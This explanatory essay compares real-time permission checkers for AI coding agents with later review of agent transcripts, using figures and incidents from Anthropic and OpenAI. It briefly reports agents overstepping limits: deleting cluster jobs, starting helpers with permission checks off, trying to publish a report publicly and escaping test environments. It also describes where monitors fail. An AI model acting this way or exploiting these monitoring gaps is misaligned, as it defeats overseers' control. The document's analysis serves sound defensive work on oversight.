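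A later review can examine one or more whole sessions and find patterns that no single action reveals. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), attackers have used stolen accounts or keys against Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

Review after the fact can also use a stronger model and more computation, because no agent is waiting for the answer. Auto mode's checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described its design, while the monitors that reviewed Anthropic's internal sessions afterwards ran on the more capable Opus 4.6.

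The two checks also use different information. The auto mode checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Leaving these out prevents the agent from persuading the checker to approve an action, and keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching the checker. But if an agent asks to cancel a job, the checker may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic's later review also covers the agent's written reasoning, which may reveal an intention that its actions do not.

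Anthropic (2025) already listed offline monitoring of Claude Code in its pilot report on sabotage risk. By April 2026, its pipeline worked in three stages:

1. Monitors read a share of the prompts and outputs from internal use and flag suspicious ones.
2. Further filters remove common false alarms and summarise the most worrying cases. For one of the monitors, they discard 95% of the flags.
3. Researchers read about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's run) a week and escalate them if needed.

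One monitor flagged 96% of test conversations that Anthropic had selected for stealthiness, 72% of artificial examples that contained only a single piece of reasoning, and 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. To test the filters, Anthropic put five transcripts from an exercise into a day's traffic, and the filters passed four of them on. Five cases are too few to establish a reliable rate. Anthropic warns that detection could be very poor if a model knew the system's weaknesses.

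Long sessions can make detection harder. On one difficult benchmark, the monitor's detection rate fell when the harmful actions were a small part of a very long transcript. Anthropic runs its monitor many times over a single transcript, which should reduce this problem.

Human attention is scarcer than computing power, so the pipeline filters flagged incidents before they reach a researcher. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster, apparently by accident. The monitors flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the filters were prioritising other kinds of risk. A published detection rate for the first-stage monitors therefore overstates how often a person learns of a violation.

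The delay can also be long. If researchers reviewed flagged actions once a week, each action would wait three and a half days on average. An agent that acted every 3 seconds would take about 100,000 further actions in that time. The delay may not matter if the harm is to a file that someone can restore. Anthropic similarly considers later monitoring a significant defence "against the threats that we can recover from".

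### The case for blocking

When harm cannot be undone, only a check before the action can help. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode denied the request and asked the user what to do. If the report had been published and a reviewer had found it the next day, the company could have removed the page, but not any copies people had already made.

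In another incident, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of programs on a cluster and to delete training jobs using hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. The later review had flagged similar mass deletions by Mythos Preview only after the jobs were gone.

A gate can also support the later review. Anthropic thinks its blocking measures make some attacks harder to carry out without the later monitors noticing.

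OpenAI's version is called Auto-review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how it works with a sandbox. Codex may act freely inside the sandbox, but has to request permission for anything outside it, and a separate agent approves or denies the request. Their illustration from OpenAI's internal use follows 10,000 actions:

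| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Run inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Go to the reviewing agent | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex finds a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex asks the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. It also denied 99.3% of actions in which hostile text had led an agent to try to run outside code or send data out.

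These results describe the reviewer's judgement on the requests it receives. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that the system evaluates only requests to cross a boundary, so the sandbox has to contain every other action. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the system as a guarantee of security or as protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions. They recommend further monitoring for that risk, including monitoring of the model's reasoning.

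### A gate in time with the wrong answer

Auto mode shows that a check can happen in time and still be wrong. Its checker first gives a quick yes or no, and is told to block when in doubt. If its first answer is to block, it evaluates the same action again, reasoning step by step. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
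| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases of an overeager agent | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage reduces false alarms but increases misses, because it examines only the actions that the quick stage has flagged. It can change a block to an approval, but it can't catch an action that the quick stage has allowed.

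In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The checker took this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. The agent waited for the check to finish, but the checker allowed the damaging command.

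With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the checker. In tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the share of artificial attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were deliberately difficult, so neither figure predicts the miss rate in ordinary use.

### What blocking costs

Every check before an action delays the agent, and better judgement usually takes longer. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models better recognised risk and the user's intentions, yet Auto-review used GPT-5.4 Thinking at its low reasoning setting. OpenAI describes the system as a compromise that gives up some speed for security.

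A two-stage check limits the delay by reasoning carefully only about actions that a quick first check flags. Suppose the quick check takes 0.3 seconds per action and careful reasoning takes 5 seconds (both times are invented). Reasoning about 1,000 harmless actions would take 5,000 seconds. If the quick check ran first and flagged 8.5% of them, which is Anthropic's figure, only 85 would need reasoning, and the total would be 300 + 425 = 725 seconds.

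At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent whose every action was checked would trigger a false alarm about once in every 250 harmless actions. If each one ended the task, long sessions would rarely finish. Auto mode therefore gives the agent the reason for a denial and lets it try a safer approach, so an unnecessary block usually leads to just one retry.

Asking a person avoids some of the checker's mistakes but introduces others. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They then gave the same commands to auto mode.

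| Who blocked the dangerous command | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 |
| Auto mode only | 800 |
| The tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked only six more commands than auto mode alone, bringing the total to just under 90%. The testers' block rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

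People may be more careful with their own code than with a test project, so the 13.6% may not apply to a developer protecting a live database. Anthropic's usage data suggest the same habit, though the company has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions. Users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often and give users more to judge. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

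Frequent interruptions also lead people to remove the gate, and a strict gate that users turn off protects them less than a moderate one they keep. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users allowed every command that begins with `python`, which can start almost any program. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* adds that approving every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

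### Routes outside both checks

Published error rates apply only to actions that reach a monitor. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* by rud.is describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log or include in its automated review. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start helper agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs.

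Anthropic learned of these agents from the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. According to rud.is, Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have blocked the permission bypass, though its later monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

A single setting can also disable both blocking and recording. From May 2025 to April 2026, outside contractors who rated Anthropic's models used them without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, across about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later checked the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. It could do this only because the transcripts were stored separately from the flags. Operators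 should keep recording independent of blocking so that they can still review what happened when blocking is off.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an earlier risk report did not include these platforms as a source of risk. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of confirming an outside tip. Almost all the exposure came before anyone at the company knew, so a faster response would have made little difference.

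According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that agents had left test environments and gained access to outside systems, and EU investigations appeared close by December. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

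Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The check now comes before a kind of harm that Anthropic could not reverse because the affected systems belonged to others.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi doubts that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring would reveal a model behaving badly, since the company found its own incidents only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. This is a strong objection to relying on small samples but a weaker one to reviewing transcripts after the fact, because the transcripts contained the evidence and a broader search found it.

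### Better judgement or an earlier verdict

An operator may have to choose between a quick gate and a slower, more accurate review. Suppose the gate catches 80% of harmful actions and the later review catches 95%. Let *f* be the share of the harm that a late verdict can still avoid or repair. The gate alone leaves 20% of the harm, and the review alone leaves 1 − 0.95*f*. If their errors are independent, using both leaves 0.2 × (1 − 0.95*f*).

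| Kind of harm | Assumed *f* | Left by the gate | Left by the review | Left by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible in a single step | 0% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Cumulative | 60% | 20% | 43% | 9% |
| Reversible | 95% | 20% | 10% | 2% |

The late review does better than the gate when harm is reversible, despite the delay, but even a perfect review would undo none of the harm from a single irreversible step. The review and the gate do equally well when *f* is about 84%, so the operator needs a realistic estimate of how much recovery is possible. Testing the backups would inform that estimate better than testing the monitor.

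The last column is probably too optimistic if both checks use similar models, because they may misunderstand the same actions. Anthropic's checker and its later monitors are Claude models, though they see different information. An operator could measure the overlap by giving both checks the same labelled cases and counting the violations both miss.

A slow review can block a code change because the proposed code can wait for approval while the agent continues with other work. At Anthropic, people review code before it enters shared codebases, and a Claude model checks for security flaws and for changes that don't match their stated purpose.
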